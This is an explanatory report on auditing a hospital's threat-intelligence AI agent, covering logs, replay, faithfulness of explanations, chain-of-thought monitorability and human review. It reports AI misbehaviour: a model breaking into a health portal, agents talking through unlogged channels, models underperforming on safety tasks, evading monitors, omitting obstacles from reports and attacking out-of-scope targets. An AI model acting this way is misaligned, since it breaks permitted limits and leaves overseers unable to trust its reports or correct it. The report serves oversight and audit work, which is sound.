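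A hospital's agent that summarises reports is in a very different situation from agents given impossible hacking tasks, but the incentive could still arise if a team uses the log to train the agent or judge its performance. Blocking the agent's access to the log is an easy precaution in any case.

The gateway should write the log entries and store them on a machine the agent can't reach. The agent can still submit notes and drafts, which the gateway labels as the agent's own words. The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to change the log either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that when an organisation keeps an append-only log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. They have to take less on trust if the auditor holds a fingerprint of the log.

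### Looking for what the log left out

The gateway can record only what passes through it. The agents in METR's investigation communicated through a system that OpenAI provided for installing software, so a log of authorised messages between agents would not have included their conversations. To find such gaps, the hospital has to compare the log with a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a firewall that all outgoing traffic must pass through.

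METR similarly took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with a sample this small, the true share could be about 6 percentage points higher or lower. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the computing environments had been reset.

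The hospital could pick 50 outgoing connections from the firewall's log and look for each in the agent's log. If all 50 are there, it can be about 95% sure that the agent's log is missing no more than roughly 6% of such connections. It should also look for the agent's logged connections in the firewall's log, because an entry with no match there may be false. Neither check reveals an action that is missing from both logs.

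Zhao extends this approach to the claims that organisations make about their agents. "An analyst approves every assessment" can't be checked as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or the records that would settle it. The hospital could instead claim that "every assessment the agent emailed outside the security team in May had an analyst's prior approval for that exact version". It would also name the mail server and the review system as the sources of the records, and then compare them:

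- If the mail server delivered an assessment for which the review system has no approval, the claim is false, provided that the approval records for that period are complete.
- If the mail records are complete and every delivery has a matching approval, the evidence supports the claim.
- If the approvals from one afternoon are lost and the rest match, nobody can decide, and the hospital should say which record is missing.

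Entry 12 includes the fingerprint for this comparison. Without it, the agent could revise draft 1 after 07:53 and send the new version under the old approval. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval covering it. The confirmation in the agent's log didn't count because the policy required the server's approval for that recipient and attachment.

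### Records that nobody reads in time

A complete log can still fail if nobody looks at it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model, which it was running internally, research questions to answer from public statistics, a task similar to a threat intelligence agent's work. The model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

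Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents the Australian government released to parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, and notified the responsible agency by email on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

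OpenAI had enough records to work out what its model had done when it broke into an Australian government health portal. But according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it began reviewing its earlier runs only after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, the break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer. The portal's owners hadn't noticed it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted the investigation to find out why.

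Reading the records late has been expensive for OpenAI, which was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data, according to Kitson (2026) in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The News International reports in *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* that OpenAI had by then notified over 100 organisations and expected to find more.

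GNAT's developers considered logging the agents' actions without blocking any of them, but rejected the idea because an agent could do damage before anyone read the log. Blocking covers only the actions that somebody thought to forbid, so a team also needs alerts for unusual ones. The hospital's gateway should have alerted someone at 02:37, when the agent tried to block a domain without permission. Other good triggers include a connection to an unfamiliar address, a missing entry number, and a run that starts but never records an end. Each alert should go to a named person on duty, since checking an inbox once a day would repeat the delay in Australia.

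### Replaying a run and running it again

A reviewer who wants to know in August how the agent reached its conclusion in May can replay the run by going through the stored inputs and outputs in order. She will see the search results the agent received, the note it wrote and the draft it saved. The replay doesn't run the model, so it is the same every time and still works after the provider has withdrawn the model. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for such replays, which seals the record of a whole session with a digital signature and a timestamp from an outside service.

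She can also ask the model the same question again, but the answer may differ even if nobody has changed anything at the hospital. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't always make the answers identical, because servers may carry out the same calculations in a slightly different order. This can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that word. The provider may also have updated the model.

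The sources also change, so a search in August would return the corrected version of report 1. Once a provider retires a model, customers can't rerun it unless they can download and keep its files.

The reviewer can separate some of these causes by giving the model the saved documents instead of letting it search again. Suppose she does this 20 times with the original model version, and the answer is Group A in 13 runs and insufficient evidence in 7. The documents were the same each time, so the variation comes from the model. She could then add the text of report 4 and repeat the test. If the answer is Group A in only 4 of the next 20 runs, the agent's failure to open that report probably mattered a great deal.

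Rerunning the agent on saved results works only if the model requests nothing it didn't request in May. If it requests a different search, the saved record has no result for it, and the reviewer must either stop that run or mix in new material. A rerun also can't establish what the agent did in May. Even if all 20 reruns name Group A, the original run may have reached that answer in a different way.

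### Common formats for agent telemetry

Telemetry is the data that running software sends out about its own activity, mostly to help engineers find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes naming conventions for telemetry so that different products can read one another's records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. A span records one operation, such as a model call or a search, and can link to the larger operation it belongs to. A reviewer can follow these links from the hospital's draft back to the alert that started the run.

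The conventions define names for much of what the hospital needs, including the agent's identifier and version, the requested model, the system instructions, the search text and the details of each tool call. Some products already use these names. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sets many of these fields itself.

A log that follows the conventions may still be a poor audit log. In OpenTelemetry's example, each retrieved document has only an identifier and a relevance score, which won't show what report 1 contained before its correction. The company TinyFish points out that the fields for an agent's identity show which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what limits. Teams also often store only a sample of their telemetry to save money. Sampling is reasonable for finding slow servers, but it might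 leave out a run that someone later disputes.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that they were still in "Development" status in May 2026. It also reports that one version had replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A hospital that searches its log only for the old name will miss every run after the change. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, recommends adopting the conventions but tracking the version. The simplest way is to store the version number with each entry.

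Standards for security records are no further along. Zhao describes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft requires audit records for agents to be tamper-evident and sets out seven minimum fields. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log that meets the minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

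### How much to keep, and for how long

Storing text is cheap. Suppose the hospital's agent runs 200 times a day. In each run, it reads 40 documents of 20 kilobytes each and calls the model 50 times. Each call averages 400 kilobytes because the agent has to resend much of the same text.

Saving every call in full: 200 × 50 × 400 KB = 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year

Saving each document once per run: 200 × 40 × 20 KB = 160 MB a day, or about 58 gigabytes a year

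The second method has to record which documents went into each call so that a reviewer can reconstruct the full input. Either amount would fit on one ordinary disk.

Searching the records costs far more than storing them. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, on top of the investigators' time. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct. Numbered entries with exact times would make later searches easier. A language model that searches the hospital's log will also read any hidden instructions in the saved documents, so it should have read-only access.

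A full log is dangerous if it leaks. The hospital's log could contain staff names, patients' device names, restricted reports and the identity of the analyst who asked to remain anonymous. It also shows which domains the hospital is watching and which of its machines are vulnerable, so Group A could learn more from it than from most of the hospital's other files.

The hospital can reduce this danger by separating the sensitive text from the rest of the log. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that encrypts the text, so that the chain covers only the text's fingerprints and the decisions. When the retention period ends, the system makes the text unrecoverable, marks the entry and adds a new entry about the deletion. The chain remains valid, so a reviewer can still see that the agent read a document at 02:31, though she can no longer read the document.

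A fingerprint can still reveal a short text. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can calculate a fingerprint for each within minutes and look for a match. The logging program should therefore add a long random value to each text before calculating the fingerprint, store that value with the encrypted text, and delete both together.

The hospital can't count on the model's provider to keep a second copy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), OpenAI offers eligible customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request, apart from certain images that it may have to report. A hospital may well want this arrangement to protect its patients and sources, but the gateway would then hold the only copy, and the provider couldn't confirm or contradict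 it in a dispute.

Access to the logs can also be too restricted. The proposal in ASIS International would open the stored logs only for formal investigations and audits. This protects the contents, but if nobody may look until an investigation begins, nobody can use the logs to discover that one is needed. The hospital could let the alert system read the times, tool names and refusals, and require two people's consent to open the documents.

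The Medicare case gives a rough guide to how long to keep the text, unless the law sets a longer period. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the records of the break-in would have been gone before anyone looked for them. A year would be a safer minimum for a hospital, and the material behind an assessment should be kept for as long as people use the assessment. That includes the search results the agent didn't open, because one of them is report 4, which a reviewer would most want to read.

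## Does the agent's explanation show why it reached its conclusion?

The hospital's log shows what the agent read before it named Group A, but not why it chose that name. An "explanation" of that choice can mean either a justification or a causal account. A justification is an argument that a reader can check against the evidence. A causal account describes what made the model produce its output, and checking it requires experimenting on the model.

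An explanation can justify a conclusion without being the reason the agent reached it, and vice versa. Suppose report 1 contained strong evidence, such as a password that only Group A has ever used, and the agent quoted it correctly. The evidence would justify the conclusion, but the agent might still have picked Group A from memory and found the password afterwards. The actual draft may have the opposite fault. The note "Three reports name Group A" was in the context window when the model wrote its conclusion, so it could well be the true cause, but it is a bad argument because two of the reports are copies.

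A network engineer deciding whether to search for Group A's tools needs only the justification, because the evidence is equally strong whether or not it led the agent to its conclusion. The head of threat intelligence has to decide whether the agent can handle the next hundred cases, and so needs to know what caused the conclusion. An agent that picks groups from memory will often be right about well-known attackers, but it will keep naming them when someone new attacks. The cause also matters when an analyst suspects a hidden instruction in a report, since an agent can follow one and still write a plausible argument.

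### What a justification has to contain

ODNI wrote its directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) for human analysts, but a reader can check an agent's draft against most of it. Under the directive, an assessment should separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something the author supposes in order to frame or support an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. If the argument depends on an assumption, the assessment should state the assumption and explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong.

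The assessment should also weigh plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information, and say how its main judgments differ from earlier ones. Where appropriate, it should name developments that would change them. For likelihood, the author must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
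| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

By this table, the agent's "probably" means 55% to 80%. The earlier calculation gave 43% with the copies counted once, and 20% with report 4 included. Both figures correspond to some form of "unlikely".

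ICD 203 doesn't allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In "Group A is probably responsible, with low confidence", a reader can't tell whether "with low confidence" lowers the probability or describes the evidence. Some pairs make no sense even in separate sentences, because nobody who doubts the basis for a judgment should be nearly certain of it. A 2019 critique, which ODNI (2024) later released, gives the hypothetical example of a country that "almost certainly" will invade its neighbour tomorrow, followed by a statement of low confidence in that judgment.

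The critique's main objection is that the directive never defined high, moderate and low confidence. Agencies wrote their own criteria, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. A hospital should therefore define these terms before its agent uses them. Qintel, a threat intelligence vendor, suggests three criteria: several independent sources, traces that point clearly to one attacker, and agreement across incidents. It gives a time zone in a piece of text as an example of a weak trace, because an attacker can easily fake it. A probability from the model cannot replace these criteria, and the models tested earlier were badly calibrated.

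Here is how "Group A is probably responsible" might look after a rewrite to these standards:

> We don't know who controls the domain, but Group A is unlikely to be responsible (about 20%). We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on two outside reports that contradict each other. Report 1 says that Group A controls the domain but doesn't explain how its authors identified the group, and report 4 blames Group B. Reports 2 and 3 repeat report 1. Group B, or a group that neither report 1 nor report 4 names, is more likely than Group A. We assume that the companies behind reports 1 and 4 worked separately and mean the same attacker. If two attackers used the domain at different times, both reports could be right. We would raise our estimate for Group A if a company with its own evidence also named it, or if malware on our machines matched samples from the group's earlier attacks.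 Our draft of 4 May called Group A "probably responsible" because it counted reports 2 and 3 as further evidence and left out report 4. The domain was registered on 11 April, and two of our machines contacted it. Both need examining, whichever group is responsible.

This is much longer than the original, but the network team need only read the first and last paragraphs. It also makes disagreements easier to settle. An analyst who knows that the two companies share a laboratory can point to the assumption that is wrong, which she couldn't do with the original sentence.

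### Setting the hypotheses side by side

The agent began searching for support when it was given its task, "Which group is behind this domain?", and stopped when it had three reports that agreed. Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to counter this habit of searching for support. As *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes it, the analyst lists hypotheses along one side of a matrix and evidence along the other, then looks for inconsistencies between them. The paper says that focusing on conflicts can reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a view one already holds.

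| Evidence | Group A | Group B | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospital machines contacted the domain | fits | fits | fits |
| Somebody registered the domain on 11 April | fits | fits | fits |
| Report 1 names Group A | fits | conflicts | conflicts |
| Report 4 names Group B | conflicts | fits | conflicts |

The network log and the registration date fit every hypothesis, so neither is a reason to prefer one over another. Only the two reports distinguish the groups. The matrix also shows what evidence to look for next, such as a sample of the malware, which would fit one column and conflict with another.

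Mistakes in a matrix's rows carry over into its conflict counts. If the agent entered reports 2 and 3 separately, Group A would still have one conflict, but Group B would have three and "someone else" four. Counting conflicts also ignores how common each kind of attacker is and how strongly each item conflicts. With the copies removed, "someone else" has the most conflicts, even though most attacks on hospitals may come from groups not named in either report.

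Probabilities can take both into account. The figures below are invented, like those in the earlier calculation, and agree with them.

| | Group A | Group B | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any reports | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that report 1 would name Group A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that report 4 would name Group B | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
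| Probability after both reports | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.060. No hypothesis is more likely than not, so the rewritten assessment opens with "We don't know".

When evidence is ambiguous, a single number in a cell is too precise. The company behind report 1 sells protection against Group A, so it may be too quick to blame that group. If it would name Group A in 40% of cases where another group is responsible, instead of 20%, the probability for Group A falls from 20% to 11%. The analyst can't tell which figure is right, so she should calculate with both and report a range of 11% to 20%, which would justify "very unlikely". If the range were 11% to 70%, she would know that the company's habits mattered more than any other open question, and could spend her next hour checking its past reports.

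If an agent fills in a matrix after choosing Group A, the matrix may only restate that choice. The hospital could have the agent list the hypotheses before it searches, so the log would show whether it had listed Group B before seeing any results.

### AURA: good reasons for the wrong group

Few systems for actor attribution write justifications. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes one that does, using several cooperating agents. One agent extracts techniques, tools, malware, indicators and dates from the case. Another rewrites the question to replace phrases like "this group" with a name. A search then retrieves similar passages from a collection of threat reports, and another agent judges whether they are relevant. The last agent names the most likely group and a runner-up, and writes the justification.

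In the paper's notation, the named actor depends on the rewritten question, the extracted evidence and the retrieved passages. The justification is a function of the evidence, the passages and the named actor, so the answer is an input to its own justification. This formula may not describe the real order, because the paper also says that the model produces both at the same time. However, AURA has no step that checks whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

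Rani and Shukla put 2,199 reports in the collection and kept 30 for testing, choosing them by date so that the models could not have seen them in training. With GPT-4o as the final agent, AURA named the right group for 63% of the test reports, had it among its top two for 73%, and named the right country for 87%. With only 30 reports, the true rate for naming the right group could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. Rani and Shukla also report counting an answer as correct if any of three attempts was right, so an analyst who asks once would probably see fewer correct answers. One published score, 14.67% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would mean 4.4 reports out of 30, so it is either an average or a mistake.

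A program measured the justifications' readability, variety of vocabulary, similarity between sentences and predictability of wording. GPT-4o then scored each text from 1 to 10, with averages of 8.9 for fluency, 8.7 for coherence, 8.6 for informativeness and 7.0 for clarity. The paper calls the justifications "expert-aligned", but GPT-4o was instructed to act as an expert in language and was given only the paragraph to be judged. It didn't have the threat report or the correct answer, so its scores can't show whether the justifications were true.

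Two of AURA's wrong answers have flaws that such scores don't measure. For a report by the security company Trend Micro, AURA ranked APT29 first, although the attacker was APT28. To justify this, it cited government and military targets, the use of stolen accounts, and activity in Europe and North America, but it then attributed all of these to APT28 as well. In a matrix of evidence and suspects, this evidence would fit both groups and so wouldn't help an analyst choose between them.

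For a report by Zscaler, AURA chose Kimsuky over the correct Lazarus Group because the attackers' domains resembled those of Naver, a South Korean email provider. This argument is better because it gives a reason to prefer one group, but the conclusion is still wrong. Rani and Shukla count both cases as signs of robustness because the right group came second. That's fair if an analyst investigates both names. But a network team that acts on the first name will have a fluent explanation for searching for the wrong group's tools.

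### Testing whether the stated reason was the real one

As in the citation tests, researchers change the model's input, but here they look at whether the explanation mentions the change. Many of these tests use hints. A hospital could run one like this:

1. The analyst gives the agent the saved documents 20 times and counts how often it names Group A.
2. She runs it 20 more times with one added sentence: "The head of threat intelligence suspects Group A."
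3. If Group A comes up much more often, the sentence influenced the agent.
4. She counts how many of those explanations mention the head's suspicion.

Suppose the number of answers that agree with a suspicion rises from 8 to 18 when the prompt states that suspicion, and 5 of the 18 explanations mention it. The stated suspicion probably accounts for about 10 of the answers. Even if all 5 mentions come from those 10, the explanations for half of the influenced answers don't mention the influence.

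*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier research on this question. In 2023, researchers showed that irrelevant features of a question could sway a model without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out hints that had driven their answers, and they mentioned some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases.

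Newer experiments measure the reasoning text and the final answer separately. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, so these are rough figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) found even wider gaps in three models:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
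|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, someone who reads only the answer will almost never learn about the hint. The rates for reasoning text look far better than those from 2025, but the models, hints and scoring all differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning text has become more faithful. Scoring alone can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic methods for judging whether a reasoning text was faithful gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

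The paper also found that models mention hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. A remark about what the boss suspects is social pressure, so it may be the kind of influence that an agent's explanation is least likely to mention. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the gap between reasoning and answers, because the two scoring methods disagreed by 43 percentage points on hints that invite the model to agree with somebody.

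A faithful explanation must do more than mention what influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. This leads to three tests: the reasoning should be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer) and necessary (changing it changes the answer).

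Hint tests mostly examine completeness. To test necessity, an analyst could replace "three reports name Group A" in the agent's reasoning with "one report names Group A" and let the model continue from there. If it still writes "probably", the number of reports affected its conclusion less than the reasoning suggests. The analyst needs a model whose reasoning she can edit, which rules out many commercial ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* summarises another 2026 experiment, in which researchers read models' internal activity as they wrote. Some models had already settled on an answer but kept writing reasoning that played no part in reaching it.

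A recent test comes closer to an agent's ordinary work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two.

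OpenAI then looked for the cause in the reasoning text. Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap from 6 points to 5. Leaving out runs in which the reasoning stated an intention to secretly hold back reduced it only to 4.7. When OpenAI left out every run whose reasoning contained even a passing ethical worry, the gap fell to 0.75 points. The reasoning rarely stated an intention to hold back, but it did contain a clue to the cause. Excluding runs this way can't prove that the worries caused the poor work, and OpenAI says it can't rule out motives that never appeared in the text. Its simplest explanation is excessive caution.

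The result matters for threat intelligence because the same report mentions that Astra narrowed its analysis without saying so when it studied how to exploit vulnerabilities. A hospital's agent reads about attacks that exploit vulnerabilities every day. If it skipped part of a threat report out of caution and wrote a confident summary of the rest, its justification could be sound for everything it included.

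### Why newer models are harder to monitor

Developers read reasoning text mainly to catch misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests measure how far the reasoning contains incriminating information about what the model did wrong. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

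Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI told models to change their reasoning text in particular ways. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Telling Astra that somebody was monitoring its reasoning sometimes made the text much shorter. Some successful simulated attacks had no reasoning text, only a series of tool calls.

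OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. The tests were about sabotage and cheating, so they don't show that Astra gives worse reasons for naming an attacker, but they weaken the case for treating its reasoning as a complete record.

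The trend has continued. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that the next version was better at evading monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. The omissions may be the more immediate problem for a threat intelligence team, because analysts need to know about obstacles such as failed searches.

Pachocki et al. (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, investigated this question with two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can change its reasoning on request. Better basic text prediction and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text from other models could increase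 a model's ability to change its reasoning on request. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Neither measure amounts to deceit. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. A hospital that handles a few hundred cases a day could perhaps afford the extra computing.

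Commercial pressure pushes developers toward models whose reasoning is harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI alarmed several safety experts by using "looped" models in Astra. These models pass text through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

### When the provider shows only a summary

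Many of these experiments used downloadable models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read. A hospital that rents a commercial model may get only a summary of the reasoning, usually written by another model.

Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning, "Report 4 is from a company I don't recognise, and the other three agree, so I'll skip it." The summary might read, "Reviewed the available reports and identified the most likely actor." An analyst who read only the summary would wrongly believe that the agent had reviewed report 4, and would not see its reason for skipping it. This loss adds to whatever the reasoning already left out. If the reasoning includes 80% of what influenced an answer and the summary keeps half of that, the reader sees 40%.

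The log should therefore record whether an entry contains the full reasoning or the provider's summary. A hospital can also ask for the full text in its contract, at least for disputed cases. If the provider refuses, the hospital should read "explains its reasoning" in the sales material as a promise of a justification, and check each justification against the sources as it would any other.

### How much weight the reasoning text deserves

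The best argument for keeping reasoning text is that investigators have needed it. Alongside METR, the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the investigation would have suffered badly without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also says that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

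Reviewers can also use an agent's reasoning to distinguish errors that look the same from its actions alone. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated networks, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. According to Financial Express, the model's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits before it crossed them. Without that text, the testers might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions. But they also found that stating the limits more explicitly greatly reduced these attacks.

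The argument against relying on reasoning text is about silence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the wording "Which group is behind this domain?" pushed the agent towards naming someone. She then reads the reasoning. If a text mentions such an influence by mistake in 5% of the cases where there was none, the result depends on how often it mentions a real one:

| Real influences that the text mentions | Probability of influence if it mentions one | Probability if it doesn't |
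|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 24% |
| 25% | 83% | 44% |

The figures are invented, except for the 25%, which was the lowest result in the 2025 experiments. In both rows, a mention of an influence is strong evidence that it affected the conclusion. The lack of a mention is some evidence that it didn't if the model usually mentions its influences, but almost none if the model usually doesn't. The analyst seldom knows how often her model mentions them. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, in a note added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures in its safety tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

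Reasoning text is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. If the agent wrote that it skipped report 4 because the other three agreed, the analyst can test that explanation by moving report 4 to the top of the saved search results and running the agent 20 more times. If it opens the report in 17 of those runs, compared with 3 of 20 in the original order, the order of the results had a large effect, and the hospital can fix that whether or not the agent mentioned it.

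## When is human sign-off a real check?

Tests like these can show the hospital what mistakes its agent tends to make, but somebody still has to decide whether each new draft is good enough to use. The analyst who approved the draft about Group A took about a minute, which is hardly enough time to compare four reports.

People who read "approved by" will assume that a named person examined the basis for the conclusion, had the knowledge and time to judge it, and could have refused. If any of this is untrue, the sign-off misleads them. The power to refuse is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. An analyst whose manager complains about every draft she sends back doesn't really have that power, even if her job title says she does.

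### Before release, after release, or by policy

A person can approve a conclusion before anyone uses it. She can also review it after release, within a set time, and withdraw it if it's wrong. Or she can approve a policy under which the agent acts alone, in which case she never sees most of the results. Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails works under such a policy. It closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only those it judges malicious (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

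The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do before somebody corrects it, and how much harm a delay could do.

A policy is enough to authorise an indicator lookup, such as checking a domain's registration date. The hospital's agent may run hundreds of lookups a day, and anyone can repeat one that looks odd. The policy should cover only the lookup, because blocking the domain based on the result is a separate decision with its own risks.

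A public accusation against a group needs approval before release, preferably from two people, one of them senior enough to defend the evidence in public. The hospital can't fully take an accusation back, because news sites and other organisations' agents will have copied it. Waiting a day usually does little harm, since defenders can examine their machines without knowing who attacked them.

An urgent warning at three in the morning may have to go out labelled as unreviewed, with a review within the hour. It should contain only what readers need immediately, which is that two machines contacted a suspicious domain and somebody should examine them. The claim about Group A is doubtful and not urgent, so it can wait for approval. Splitting the draft this way works well because the urgent part is easy to check against the network log.

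A team can extend a policy gradually. In Help Net Security's *Man vs. machine*, the threat intelligence practitioner Aaron Roberts suggests starting with low-priority alerts and watching how the AI handles them before giving it more control.

### Four minutes for each assessment

Suppose the agent writes 120 assessments a day, and a careful review takes 8 minutes:

120 × 8 minutes = 960 minutes = 16 hours

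One person with an 8-hour day has half of that:

480 minutes / 120 = 4 minutes for each assessment

The reviewer can review 60 of the 120 properly each day, but then the backlog grows by a full day's work every day. Or she can approve all 120 in half the time they need. As the queue grows, she will feel pressure to do the second, even if nobody deliberately chooses it. Two reviewers could just about cover the load if they took no breaks and did no other work.

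The 8-minute review time is an assumption, but a field study suggests it is reasonable for routine work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a university's security operations centre. The three analysts who used it most took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes from loading an alert to closing it. These times include interruptions and waiting for the agent, so the review itself was shorter. But the analysts mostly had to decide whether an alert was harmless, which is easier than deciding who was behind an attack. The threat reports that Mezzi and colleagues studied averaged 3,009 words. At 250 words a minute, one report takes 12 minutes to read and four take 48. A reviewer with 8 minutes can check the cited passages only if the agent points to them.

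According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice for themselves when they have a lot to attend to.

### What security analysts did with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of several security operations centres.

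Microsoft itself ran the best experiment on security analysts. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst a queue of 25 real emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. The third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing the agent had set it. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so the researchers replaced its verdicts and explanations for two emails in each queue with false ones.

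| Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed with it | Control group, same emails |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the most important. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those who judged without it. These analysts saw the verdict and explanation together, so the experiment can't show which one misled them.

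Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, because the differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The analysts also spent more time on the malicious emails when they had the agent. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the true difference in the second row could be up to about 25 percentage points.

Agreeing with the agent also reduced false alarms. Each queue had 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, and analysts with the agent wrongly flagged about 4 fewer of them than analysts without it. That is roughly 14 fewer false alarms for each additional missed threat. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missed email does.

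Banstola and colleagues studied reviewers in ordinary work by comparing the agent's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed for 108 alerts. The analysts usually kept most of the text: at least 95% of the draft in 59 cases, and less than 75% in only 28. A score of around 50% meant they had started again. They were more independent about the conclusions, keeping the agent's verdict in only 67% of cases.

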